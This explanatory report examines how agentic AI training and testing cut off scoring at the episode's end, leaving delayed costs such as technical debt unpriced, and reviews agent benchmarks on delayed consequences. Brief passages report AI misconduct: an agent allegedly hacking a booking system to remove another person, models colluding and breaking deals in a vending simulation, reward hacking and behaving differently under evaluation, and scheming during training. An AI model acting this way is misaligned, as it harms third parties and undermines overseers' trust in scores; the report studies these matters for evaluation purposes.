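# Who bears costs after the episode ends in agentic AI deployments

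## What an episode is, and who is left with the costs after it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to act outside the conversation, for example by editing files, running programs, placing orders or sending messages. Developers train and test agents in episodes, which are bounded runs that each end with a score that no later event changes. The effects of a run can continue after it ends. Code stays in use for years after an agent writes it, a financial position can turn into a loss long after the trade, and people who work with an agent every day may slowly gain or lose skills. A delayed cost is one that an agent's action causes but that appears only after the episode ends. It is unpriced if it is not included in the agent's reward, the test score, or the accounts of whoever chose to use the agent.

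*Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for the maintainability of AI-written code, includes a task about a function that adds two numbers and is used in many parts of a program. Over three steps, the agent has to extend the function to four types of number. One solution agents submitted has a separate copy of the function for each type, although a single general definition would work for all four. Both designs pass every unit test (a small program that checks one piece of behaviour), because the tests check only the sums, not the structure of the code. But if, a year later, a maintainer had to change what happens when a sum grows too large to store, she would have to find and edit four copies and check that they still agree, instead of editing one definition.

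### How training and testing produce a score

Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, the surroundings change, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The loop repeats until the run reaches a final state or a fixed limit. The training program then adjusts the model to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Dividing training into such runs, called episodes, is an old convention. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a toolkit of practice environments, each episode starts from a randomly drawn state and runs to a final one, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward per episode.

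*SWE-Master* (2026), which documents the training of a coding agent, gives an example from software. The agent gets a code repository with a known problem and works in an isolated environment until it submits a patch, a proposed change to the code. The reward is 1 if the patch passes all the required tests and 0 if it fails any. These include tests that passed before the patch as well as tests that failed, so the reward also accounts for damage to existing behaviour where the tests cover it. A run lasts at most 150 turns or 5,400 seconds (90 minutes), and the environment reports the number of turns left after each one. An agent that reaches either limit has to submit the code as it stands, and a passing patch then earns only 0.5. The reward therefore penalises slowness during the run but does not account for problems or extra work the code causes afterwards.

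For the adjustment, the agent attempts each problem four times, and each attempt gets credit equal to its own reward minus the average reward of the other three. Suppose the agent attempted the addition task this way, and two attempts passed within the limits while two failed. Each passing attempt would get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each failing one would get 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. If one passing attempt used four copies and the other a general definition, both would still get 2/3, because the calculation doesn't include the maintainer's extra work next year.

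A test is the same kind of run without the adjustment. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) compared models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Each agent had 250 steps and two hours per problem, and a run that went over the time limit counted as unresolved. After the agent stopped, the researchers took its final patch and ran the specified tests, all of which had to pass.

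A patch that passes its tests may not even be correct today. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a manual inspection of successful patches from the original SWE-bench, which found that about 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak to verify them. Those errors already existed when the patches were scored. The four copies of the addition function, by contrast, are correct and create extra work only when someone has to change them. *SWE-CI* (2026) points out that a brittle, hard-coded fix and clean, extensible code may pass the same tests, and that the difference emerges only as the code evolves.

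### Why a run has to stop

The most obvious reason episodes are short is computing cost. Each batch in SWE-Master's training has 128 runs, four attempts at each of 32 problems. *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training agents that use tools, caps a software run at 20 minutes and gives a reward of 0 to any run that times out. If each batch had to wait a year for a maintainer's verdict before the next could start, ten batches would take ten years.

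Scores also become harder to interpret over time. Comparing four attempts is fair because all four start from the same code and face the same tests. A year later, other people have edited the code and the requirements have changed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that in any chain of tasks, the result of a later task reflects both how hard that task is and the state of the code it starts from. A slow repair may therefore have little to do with the agent's earlier patch.

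It is also hard to trace a late effect to an early action, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Chen and colleagues explain that when a single reward covers dozens of actions, splitting it equally gives credit and blame to steps that did not cause the result. Chance makes the problem worse because, as Roitman notes, random influences accumulate over a long run, so total rewards vary widely from one run to the next. A judgment made after a year would also reflect every change other people had made to the code in the meantime.

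These are good reasons to stop, but they all concern the difficulty of measurement. None is a reason to think that later effects are small.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, defines an episode as the period after an action beyond which training does not directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, an episode cannot last more than six months, because later events cannot affect any training update, and it may be much shorter. Developers also use "episode" for any convenient unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation. That unit may not match the report's definition, because training might still push a model to give up reward in one game to get more in the next.

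A short episode does not prove that the agent is short-sighted, either. The same report imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of collecting coins for all time, since pursuing that goal may yield just as many coins in the ten minutes. A supervisor can also reward an action today because she predicts that it will have good results years later. And a coding agent may well write the general addition function simply because it learned from the code of good programmers, who write it that way. Events after the episode ends put no direct pressure on the agent's training, but whether a given agent neglects them still has to be tested.

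### A long task is not a long consequence

The horizon is the span of time or steps whose consequences count. A training horizon covers the consequences that can change the reward, and a test horizon covers those that can change the test score. A short formula can express how much value falls outside the horizon. Much of the literature uses the word differently. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions needed to complete it. They also describe a popular measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a fixed success rate. Both measure the length of the work, so an agent with a time horizon of several days may still be scored only on what happens by the end of the last day.

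In one run from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs, an agent was building a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Near the end of its budget, the agent saw 778 of 780 visible tests passing and chose to submit. The scoring was all-or-nothing, so the reward was zero. That standard is demanding for a long job, but the score was still set at the end of the run and did not count any trouble the compiler's users might have had in later years.

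Short episodes with lasting costs are common in offices. An agent can choose a date format for a company's records in five minutes, and the staff may still be converting dates ten years later.

Longer tasks do bring some consequences inside the episode. An agent that works on one program for a week has to work on Friday with the decisions it made on Monday. But this happens only if the agent builds on its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) observes that in a test that starts from human-written code, the agent never faces the consequences of its own early design decisions.

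### What the later costs are

The addition function is an example of technical debt, which is extra future work that results from a software change made to meet an immediate need. That work may not arise for years, until someone has to understand, repair or extend the code.

In finance, income often comes before losses. An agent that sells insurance-like contracts collects the premiums immediately, but the claims come in months or years later. If the agent's score only counts results up to the end of the quarter, a ruinous contract can look as profitable as a sound one.

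Effects on people build up more gradually. A junior programmer who hands every bug to an agent may finish more work this month but be less able to find bugs alone next year. People's checking habits and an institution's routines can shift in the same way, and usually no one could say when the harm began.

Later effects can also be good. An agent may clean up code that nobody had time to tidy, or teach its user something, and a score taken early omits those benefits too.

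### Who may pay

Several parties are involved in any one action. The provider trains the model or sells the agent. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to work, and the user is whoever gives it the task, often an employee of the deployer. A third party is anyone affected who did not agree to be involved. The later maintainer may work for the deployer or for a client who bought the software, or may be one of a group of volunteers who look after a free program. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) adds the cloud company that hosts the model to those who may share responsibility for harm. It also reports that a user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person, a third party, from the class.

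*What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes an externality as an effect on people who are not directly involved in a transaction, which the price does not take into account. A polluting factory pays for its fuel and labour but not for its neighbours' medical bills. Its private cost is lower than the cost to society, so it produces too much.

Suppose the quick version of the addition function costs $10 to produce and later causes $60 of extra maintenance, while the careful version costs $40 and causes none. A deployer that pays only the production cost saves $30 by choosing the quick version, but the total cost to everyone is $30 higher. The $60 of maintenance is an externality if the maintainer is a volunteer elsewhere, but not if she works for the deployer, because then the same firm pays both costs. Even within one firm, the maintenance cost can go unpriced in practice when one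 department takes credit for the cheap change, another bears the later expense, and nobody connects the two.

The classic remedies fit this situation awkwardly. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax a polluter by the amount of the harm, which requires knowing that amount. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could bargain their way to an efficient result. According to Helbling, such bargaining needs clear property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or gap in knowledge between the two sides. When a cost is delayed, the person who will bear it may not yet have been hired when the agent acts, and neither side knows how large it will be. The deployer may also know little about the agent's work. Kolt (2026), who examines AI agents through the law and theory of agency (one party acting on another's behalf), counts unequal information among the central problems.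 He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

### Three cut-offs

The reward, the test and the law can each put a delayed cost back on someone who might have prevented it, but only for a limited time.

The reward is fixed when the training episode ends, after at most an hour and a half in SWE-Master. Nothing that happens to the code afterward can change the model through that episode.

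A test ends when the evaluators have their score. That score helps providers decide which model to release and deployers decide which agent to buy, so costs that appear later influence neither decision. Evaluators can delay this cut-off by testing for longer. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) calls for evaluations that go beyond immediate task completion, but warns against treating its findings as a case against coding agents in general.

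The liability window is the period after an action during which a contract or a court can still make someone pay for its effects. Its length depends on the contract and local law. Liability falls on organisations and does not change the model, and it can return a cost to the deployer or provider long after both scores are final. During the window, it helps only people who can connect their costs to the action.

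Suppose a software firm used an agent to write the addition function and delivered it to a client with a twelve-month warranty against defects. If a sum comes out wrong in the third month, the firm has to repair the function at its own expense. In the fourteenth month, the client's maintainer spends two days on the four copies. The training reward was 1, the tests passed, and the warranty has lapsed, though it might not have covered four copies that all add correctly anyway. A cost that arises after all three cut-offs stays with whoever incurs it, so the client pays for the two days.

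## Working out what a training horizon leaves out

No score included the two days that the maintainer spent on four copies of an addition function. A developer or buyer can estimate such costs in advance, starting from the return, the quantity that reinforcement learning is designed to maximize. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with less weight on later ones. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets that weight, so a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ. If a step is a month and γ is 0.98, an hour of work a year from now counts as about 47 minutes.

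### The return and its tail

Call the immediate reward r(0), the reward one step later r(1), and so on, with costs as negative rewards. If counting stops after T rewards, the return splits into a counted part and a tail:

Counted: r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r(T − 1)

Tail: γᵀ·r(T) + γᵀ⁺¹·r(T + 1) + …

Suppose that no later reward or cost is larger than some amount M. The worst case is that every later step costs the full M, which makes the tail γᵀ × M × (1 + γ + γ² + …). The series in brackets adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so:

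Size of the tail ≤ γᵀ × M / (1 − γ)

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* to work out how much longer a simulated robot's run has to last before the rewards left out are too small to matter.

Compared with a careful patch, a quick one might save two hours today but add half an hour of upkeep in each of the next 24 months. Whether it saves time overall depends on how many of those months are counted.

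| Counting stops | Net hours saved, no discount | Net hours saved, 2% monthly discount |
|---|---|---|
| At merge, when the patch joins the main code | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| After month 4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| After month 12 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| After month 24 | −10.0 | −7.4 |

The patch saves two hours, so it comes out ahead if it is scored at merge. By month 4, upkeep has cancelled that saving. Total upkeep is 12 hours, or about 9.4 hours after discounting. Discounting therefore removes about a fifth of the upkeep, while stopping at merge leaves out all of it. The discount would have to reach about 20% a month to reduce the upkeep to two hours.

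The bound is much higher than the true figure. With T = 1 and M = half an hour, it allows a tail of up to 24.5 hours, because it assumes that the upkeep never ends. Someone who knew only that upkeep could not exceed half an hour a month would have to follow the code for 160 months, more than 13 years, to be sure of missing less than one discounted hour, but could stop after 24 months if they also knew that the firm would retire the program by then. If γ is 1, the bound is infinite, so only an end date can limit the tail. Knowing how long the code will stay in use therefore helps more in estimating late costs than choosing the right discount rate.

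### Why the cut-off hides the cost

Training for language-model agents usually doesn't discount later rewards. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, and that in many setups the model gets one reward at the end, as it does in SWE-Master. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, as a result, every step in a run has the same return, the final reward, under GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The upkeep doesn't affect that return, because all of it comes after the final reward.

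A few developers do use a discount factor (γ) below 1, but they apply it per turn of the agent's work rather than per month of the code's life. *GEM* (2025) describes a small model that learned to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, hearing after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led the model to use fewer guesses, close to the optimum of about 5.6. This kind of discount encourages an agent to finish sooner, but next year's maintenance comes after the episode ends, so it has zero weight whatever the value of γ.

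### Reaching the end and running out of time

Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish termination from truncation. In a termination, the task is over, as when a walking robot falls down. In a truncation, the training program ends the episode although the task could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the two need different treatment. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the program should add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed to the rewards so far, a step called bootstrapping.

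One of their toy problems closely resembles the quick patch. An agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or jump, for a reward of 1, into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. If only the first T steps count, the best plan is to wait until the last step and jump. If the agent also counts an estimate of what follows, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless stay in the trap is worth −100, or −99 when discounted by one step. The jump is then worth 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent should stay where it is.

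Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. When it trained on 300-step episodes and was told how much time was left, it learned to dive at the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping, which does not treat the cut-off as the end of the task, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

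For the quick patch, a correct estimate at merge would be −9.4 hours, which lowers its score from +2 to −7.4. But bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, as Pardo and colleagues point out, and these were easy to get for the hopping robot. A robot in mid-hop at step 200 is in much the same state as at step 50, and the program already had data on what came after step 50. A coding agent that always starts with a fresh problem and stops at submission never produces data on the tenth month of maintenance. The estimate also covers only what the reward measures, so if the reward is for passing tests, even a perfect estimate would predict test results and not the maintainer's hours.

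Most language-model training has no such estimate to add. Yang and colleagues found that methods without a learned value estimate dominate and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. Developers do deal with truncation, but only of the agent's own work. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to do research, gives a fixed penalty to any run that hits its limit. The penalty affects the average for the group of attempts, but the model does not learn directly from the truncated run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training effort that discarded truncated runs. Many good runs were long, so the filter threw away most of each batch, and learning stalled until the developers raised the limit.

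An ordinary submission is also a cut-off. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows a coding agent 60 turns in training and 150 in testing, and in both cases scores it by running the submitted patch in a fresh container, a clean copy of the working environment. The training program treats submission as a termination, but it is a truncation for the repository because people go on using and changing the code.

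### What happens to work that nobody measures

Economists studied a similar problem before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In their opening example, tying teachers' pay to test scores may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In the main version of the model, how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, so if only one task earns a bonus, the worker puts every hour into that task.

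The best contract may then contain no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose unmeasured care is essential to the value of the job, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They assume that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it among tasks as the client asks.

They also analyse a worker who produces output for sale now and looks after an asset whose later value nobody can measure. This fairly describes a coding agent working on a codebase. If the employer owns the asset, the best contract again pays a fixed wage. If the worker owns it, strong rewards for output can be best, because the worker now bears the loss from neglecting the asset. A fixed wage doesn't work in reinforcement learning, because the training program can't learn from a reward that never varies. An AI model can't own a codebase, but a deployer or provider can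 be made to pay for its upkeep.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. They use a number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, for how much the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the owner's real aims, which the agent may have absorbed. The agent gives a quality outside the score only 1 − λ of its proper weight. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between passing tests and reducing upkeep, the owner values both equally, and quality in each rises with the square root of the hours spent. The best split for the owner is five hours each. If the score leaves out upkeep and gives tests the same weight the owner does, the agent spends two hours on upkeep when λ is 0.5 and about six minutes when λ is 0.9.

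Wang and Huang prove that any agent of this kind under-invests in what the score omits, but they only assume that λ is above zero. They suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Their model also makes each quality depend only on the effort spent on it, which rules out a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom allow, where work on one task makes another easier. For example, if writing clear code helps an agent pass its tests, rewarding it for passing will also encourage clear code.

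Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* what happens if optimization goes on indefinitely. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In their example, a recommender system that optimizes for advertising revenue and engagement at first raises total value, then lowers it by reducing content diversity and community well-being.

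Low values for the omitted attributes can be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person's welfare falls below any given level if two more conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The theorem assumes a fixed objective and complete optimization, whereas developers stop training early and revise their rewards. The same paper shows that two remedies can work in theory: holding the omitted attributes constant, which resembles rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks feasible, and updating the objective at regular intervals. Updating depends on a person seeing the damage in time, which is difficult when the maintenance work appears months after the code is merged.

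### Does a short horizon make an agent short-sighted?

These results predict neglect only when taking care would lower the agent's score and the score controls its behaviour. Either condition may fail, because careful work may raise the score before the episode ends, or the agent may keep good habits it learned from human-written code.

Some evidence suggests that models learn both good and bad habits from human-written training text. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) trained each of three models on a public set of Python code and, separately, on a cleaned version of the same set. Training on the cleaned version reduced "code smells", or surface signs of poor design, while training on the original increased them.

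*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. This is evidence against the idea that training models to pass tests steadily makes everything else about their code worse. But costs can appear long after an episode ends. In one benchmark, the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks, and an attacker may not find such a flaw for years.

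Studies of later maintenance also have mixed results. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reports that agents solved up to 13.1% fewer tasks when they built on agent code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* attributes the extra difficulty to tests of earlier behaviour that already fail when a later task begins, not to less maintainable code. A developer can catch many of these failures at merge by running all the old tests.

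To find out whether the cut-off itself causes neglect, a developer would have to change only the reward. *RLPF* (2026) did this for program speed, keeping the model, data, random seed and training method the same. When the reward covered only correctness, 36.6% of the correct programs failed to run faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% when it also covered speed. Speed can be measured immediately, so this result shows the effect of leaving a quality out of the reward but doesn't test the effect of delay. An equivalent test for upkeep would train one copy of a model on scores given when its code is merged, and another on scores given after several later changes to the code. If both copies wrote code that was equally easy to maintain, the early cut-off would not be the problem.

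Other comparisons would separate the remaining explanations:

- If good habits come from human text, the model should show them before reinforcement learning starts. If upkeep then rises as test scores improve, the training is eroding them.
- If careful work pays within the episode, it should decline on tasks where the agent never has to reuse its own code.
- If the agent lacks the skill, telling it that people will maintain the code for two years should make little difference. If its code improves, it could have written better code all along.

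These comparisons all need matched starting points. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the average difference in outcome between two actions is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both runs start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. Replaying the same text isn't enough, because files, services or other hidden parts of the environment may still differ. Experiments on short-sighted behaviour have begun to make some of these comparisons.

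### Listing what the agent leaves behind

Whoever approves a deployment can't wait for those experiments, but they can list what each kind of run will leave behind. The simplest method is to compare the state of files, accounts, data and people before and after a trial run. For each difference, the approver can record who inherits it, when a cost could appear and whether any score includes that cost. The table gives typical entries, which will vary between deployments.

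| What remains | Who inherits it | When the cost appears | Does a score count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch that works but is awkward to change | The next maintainer | At the next related change | No, if the score covers only test results |
| Old tests that now fail | Whoever takes the next task | At the next task | Yes, if the score includes all the old tests |
| A new outside library | The maintainer and the security team | When the library changes or its authors abandon it | Rarely |
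| A running service or an unused access key | Operations staff | With the next bill, or after a break-in | No, if scoring uses only the patch in a fresh container |
| A new format for company records | Every team that reads them | When another system needs a different format | Rarely |
| An open financial position | The deployer or its clients | When prices move or a claim arrives | Only up to the scoring date |
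| A user's habit of not checking | The user and the employer | Gradually, or at the first serious error | Almost never |

The second column should name a team or a person, not just "the company", and note whether they agreed to the work and have a budget for it. In the third column, a range of dates is better than a single guess, and it can be compared with the dates when the reward, the test and any warranty end. For the last column, someone should read the scoring code, because a score described as measuring "quality" may only check whether a set of unit tests passes.

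Each cost that no score includes then needs a rough estimate, which is the hours or money per month multiplied by the number of months it will last. Only the difference from the realistic alternative matters, since careful code needs upkeep too. If nobody can say how long the cost will last, dividing the immediate saving by the extra monthly cost gives the number of months until the saving is used up. The quick patch saves two hours and adds half an hour of work a month, so it breaks even at four months, and the person approving it only has to ask the maintainer whether the code will still be in use after that.

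## Testing whether an agent acts on delayed consequences

A list of what an agent leaves behind shows where delayed costs could arise, but not whether the agent takes them into account. Testing that requires a run long enough for the agent's early choices to affect its later results, and simulated businesses can fit months of consequences into one run. The results are hard to interpret, though, because an agent that goes bankrupt may have ignored the future, or it may have misread its records, lost its notes or bought badly. Only the first of these is horizon myopia, which means choosing what is better within the horizon even though it makes later outcomes worse. An agent that tries to plan ahead and fails needs a different remedy.

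### Building a test that tells them apart

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes of the company Oro AI, 2026) presents SMB Bench, which has four features that help to separate the two. An agent runs the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular accounts, all restaurants or caterers. Each morning begins as a new conversation, so the agent must keep notes. It can search the sales records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and turn on "cover" for an account. If stock runs short, cover automatically buys the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

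The first feature is a set of 18 matched worlds, made up of six businesses in three versions each. In the normal version, customers who receive short deliveries go on ordering as before. In the customer-loss version they order less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce an account's order volume by two-thirds. The supplier-shock version also makes the cheapest supplier unreliable for orders placed from day 21. Everything the agent can see on day 0 is identical in all three. An agent that turns on cover only where short deliveries drive customers away has responded to that consequence, whereas a cautious agent might turn it on in every version.

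As a baseline for profits, Bansal and colleagues wrote a fixed buying rule that uses the last 14 days of sales to order enough from the cheapest supplier to cover demand until delivery, plus a day and a half of spare stock. The rule keeps no notes, and it earned an average of $6,412 per quarter. A scripted expert, which follows wholesalers' usual practices and covers every account from the start, earned $10,795. A solver that knew the future earned $16,923, so there was plenty of room to do better than the rule.

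A researcher can use replay to check what a missed action would have been worth. The simulator can restore any morning exactly, so the researcher can change one order, run the quarter to its end and compare the profits.

Finally, the closing valuation deducts for damage that has not yet reached the accounts. It writes off stock that will spoil before anyone buys it. If short deliveries have led a customer to order less, it also deducts 30% of the value of 28 days' lost sales. For a customer whose orders have fallen from $300 a day to $100, the charge would be $200 × 28 × 0.3 = $1,680. Without this charge, an agent could save money by neglecting customers in the last few weeks.

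### Who beat the fixed rule

Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs of 16 models. Only three models beat the rule on average: Claude Fable 5.2 ($7,275), Gemini 4 Carbon ($7,703) and GPT-6 Astra ($7,749). None did so in every run, and all three earned at least $3,000 less than the scripted expert. The averages combine very different results from normal quarters and "changed" quarters, in which customers react to shortfalls and, in half the tasks, a supplier also fails.

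| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $5,459 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $3,594 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $2,465 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,905 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $12,741 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | $16,171 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | $12,825 |

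Claude Opus 5.5 came within $650 of the rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind it in changed quarters. It could run an ordinary business, so general weakness doesn't explain its losses well. GPT-6 Luna lost money even when customers were forgiving.

The drop still doesn't measure short-sightedness alone, because poor buying can produce a large drop by itself. An agent that often runs out of stock, for whatever reason, will lose more customers in a world where customers react. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail bought less than the rule, by 5% to 42% by weight. To separate the explanations, the researchers had to look at what the agents wrote and did.

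### Writing down a problem and acting on it

The nine models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of these, the agent wrote that an account's orders were falling because the agent had delivered short. It extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing this in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 noted the link in 26 runs and never acted on it in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on cover until day 71.

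The figure of 12 shows that agents often noticed a delayed effect without responding promptly. They may still have protected customers in some of the other 311 quarters, because the count leaves out cover that an agent had already set up in the first two days, and partial or slower responses also fail the three-morning test.

In one run, Gemini 4 Argon responded well. It covered two accounts on day 2. On day 10 it saw that those two were ordering as much as before, while orders from the other four had roughly halved, and it covered those four the same morning.

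Such cases could be chance, so Bansal and colleagues compared matched worlds. For 15 models, they measured how much the share of covered account products rose between day 14 and day 88, and subtracted the rise in the same model's normal quarters, when no customers were leaving. The difference should be positive if agents learned from losing customers, but it was not reliably positive for any model. The largest was 20 percentage points, for Claude Fable 5.2, with a 95% interval from −4 to +44. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, extended cover more in the normal quarters.

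This comparison could easily miss a real effect, because it had at most 18 runs per model in each version and models that started high had no room to rise. Gemini 4 Carbon already had full cover on day 14 in both versions, which suggests a cautious habit. GPT-6 Astra had covered 94% by day 14 in customer-loss quarters but 78% in normal ones, so it may have learned in the first two weeks.

The replays tested a simpler failure, empty shelves. After a product had been out of stock for at least a quarter of the week's opening hours, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes calling for more stock but raised their orders in only eight cases. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes with the noted orders placed, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the agents' own advice was good, at least in the simulator. The replays did not cover customer protection, so they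 give no estimate of what acting in time would have been worth in the 57 quarters in which an agent wrote down the link but did not act in time.

Some of these failures came from trouble saving notes, not from a lack of foresight. The notebook rejected any entry over 4,000 bytes, and Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite all its notes at once. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything. Anyone who audits an agent this way should read its notes as well as the provider's summaries of its reasoning. In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol recorded in their notebooks why they had held back an order, but the reason never appeared in the summaries.

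### When agents do too much

In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), agents sometimes spent too little on protection and sometimes too much, which suggests that caring too little about the future is not the only reason they fail. The agents manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while ports clog, suppliers fail and demand shifts. They see only noisy signs of these events and must explain every order in writing. A score of 0 matches the cost of a simple rule that ignores the signs. A score of 1 matches the cost of a program that sees the same signs as the agent but also knows the true odds of each event and works out the probabilities exactly.

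All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. The last two did worse than the simple rule, even though they spotted problems slightly faster than the others.

In one run, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in goods and ordered 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. It paid heavily to avoid future shortages, which is the opposite of horizon myopia. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 made a different mistake by counting goods stuck behind a blocked port as usable stock. It ordered nothing and had empty shelves for the last four weeks.

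During long disruptions, 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem still ended in a shortage. Deb and Krishnan warn against reading this as simple inaction, because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice and the hardest to fix. In some weeks, the order that would have helped needed to be placed much earlier.

### Running a company for 500 days

Tests of this kind go back to Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, made by the testing company Andon Labs. This version lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. In a newer version, where agents compete on the same street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*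 (Vending Times, 2026).

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a software company with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 days, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, develops the product and negotiates with large clients. Costs come immediately, while revenue and reputation follow weeks later. The score is the cash left on the last day.

Each of 16 models had three attempts. Only three finished above $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. In Sol's other two runs, its company went bankrupt at around day 190. A rule that fixed prices and spending in advance and adjusted little else made $15.8 million.

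But Chen, Narasimhan and Liu chose that rule from 24 versions after testing them all in the same simulation the agents faced. The rule also used the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each customer group, which the agents had to work out from sales data. Its success shows that a simple policy can work, but not that a manager without inside knowledge would have found it.

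Chen, Narasimhan and Liu then told agents to maximize their cash over just 50 days, and every model they tested still lost money. A competent agent that cared only about its cash on day 50 would have avoided spending that it could not recover by then. The losses therefore point to weak execution, with the agents misjudging what their spending would bring in even over a few weeks. This result does not rule out short-sightedness over longer periods. A new company may need more than 50 days to earn back its first costs, so a fixed rule run over the same period would show how much profit was possible.

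The best long run is also evidence against short-sightedness. Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 while it spent money on acquiring customers and developing its product, and that investment later paid off many times over. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending to protect its cash and finished with about $71,000. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu also asked the agents each week to predict their cash four weeks ahead, which tests foresight more directly than the final balance does. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt.

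Results also depend on the software around the model. Fable 5 and Sol both earned less when they worked through their makers' standard coding tools, where they took fewer steps per simulated day. A deployer should therefore test the complete agent it plans to use.

Newer models have done better against a fixed rule. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies competed in one market for 500 days. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max made money on average, while the rule lost about $47,000. The other five models did worse than the rule.

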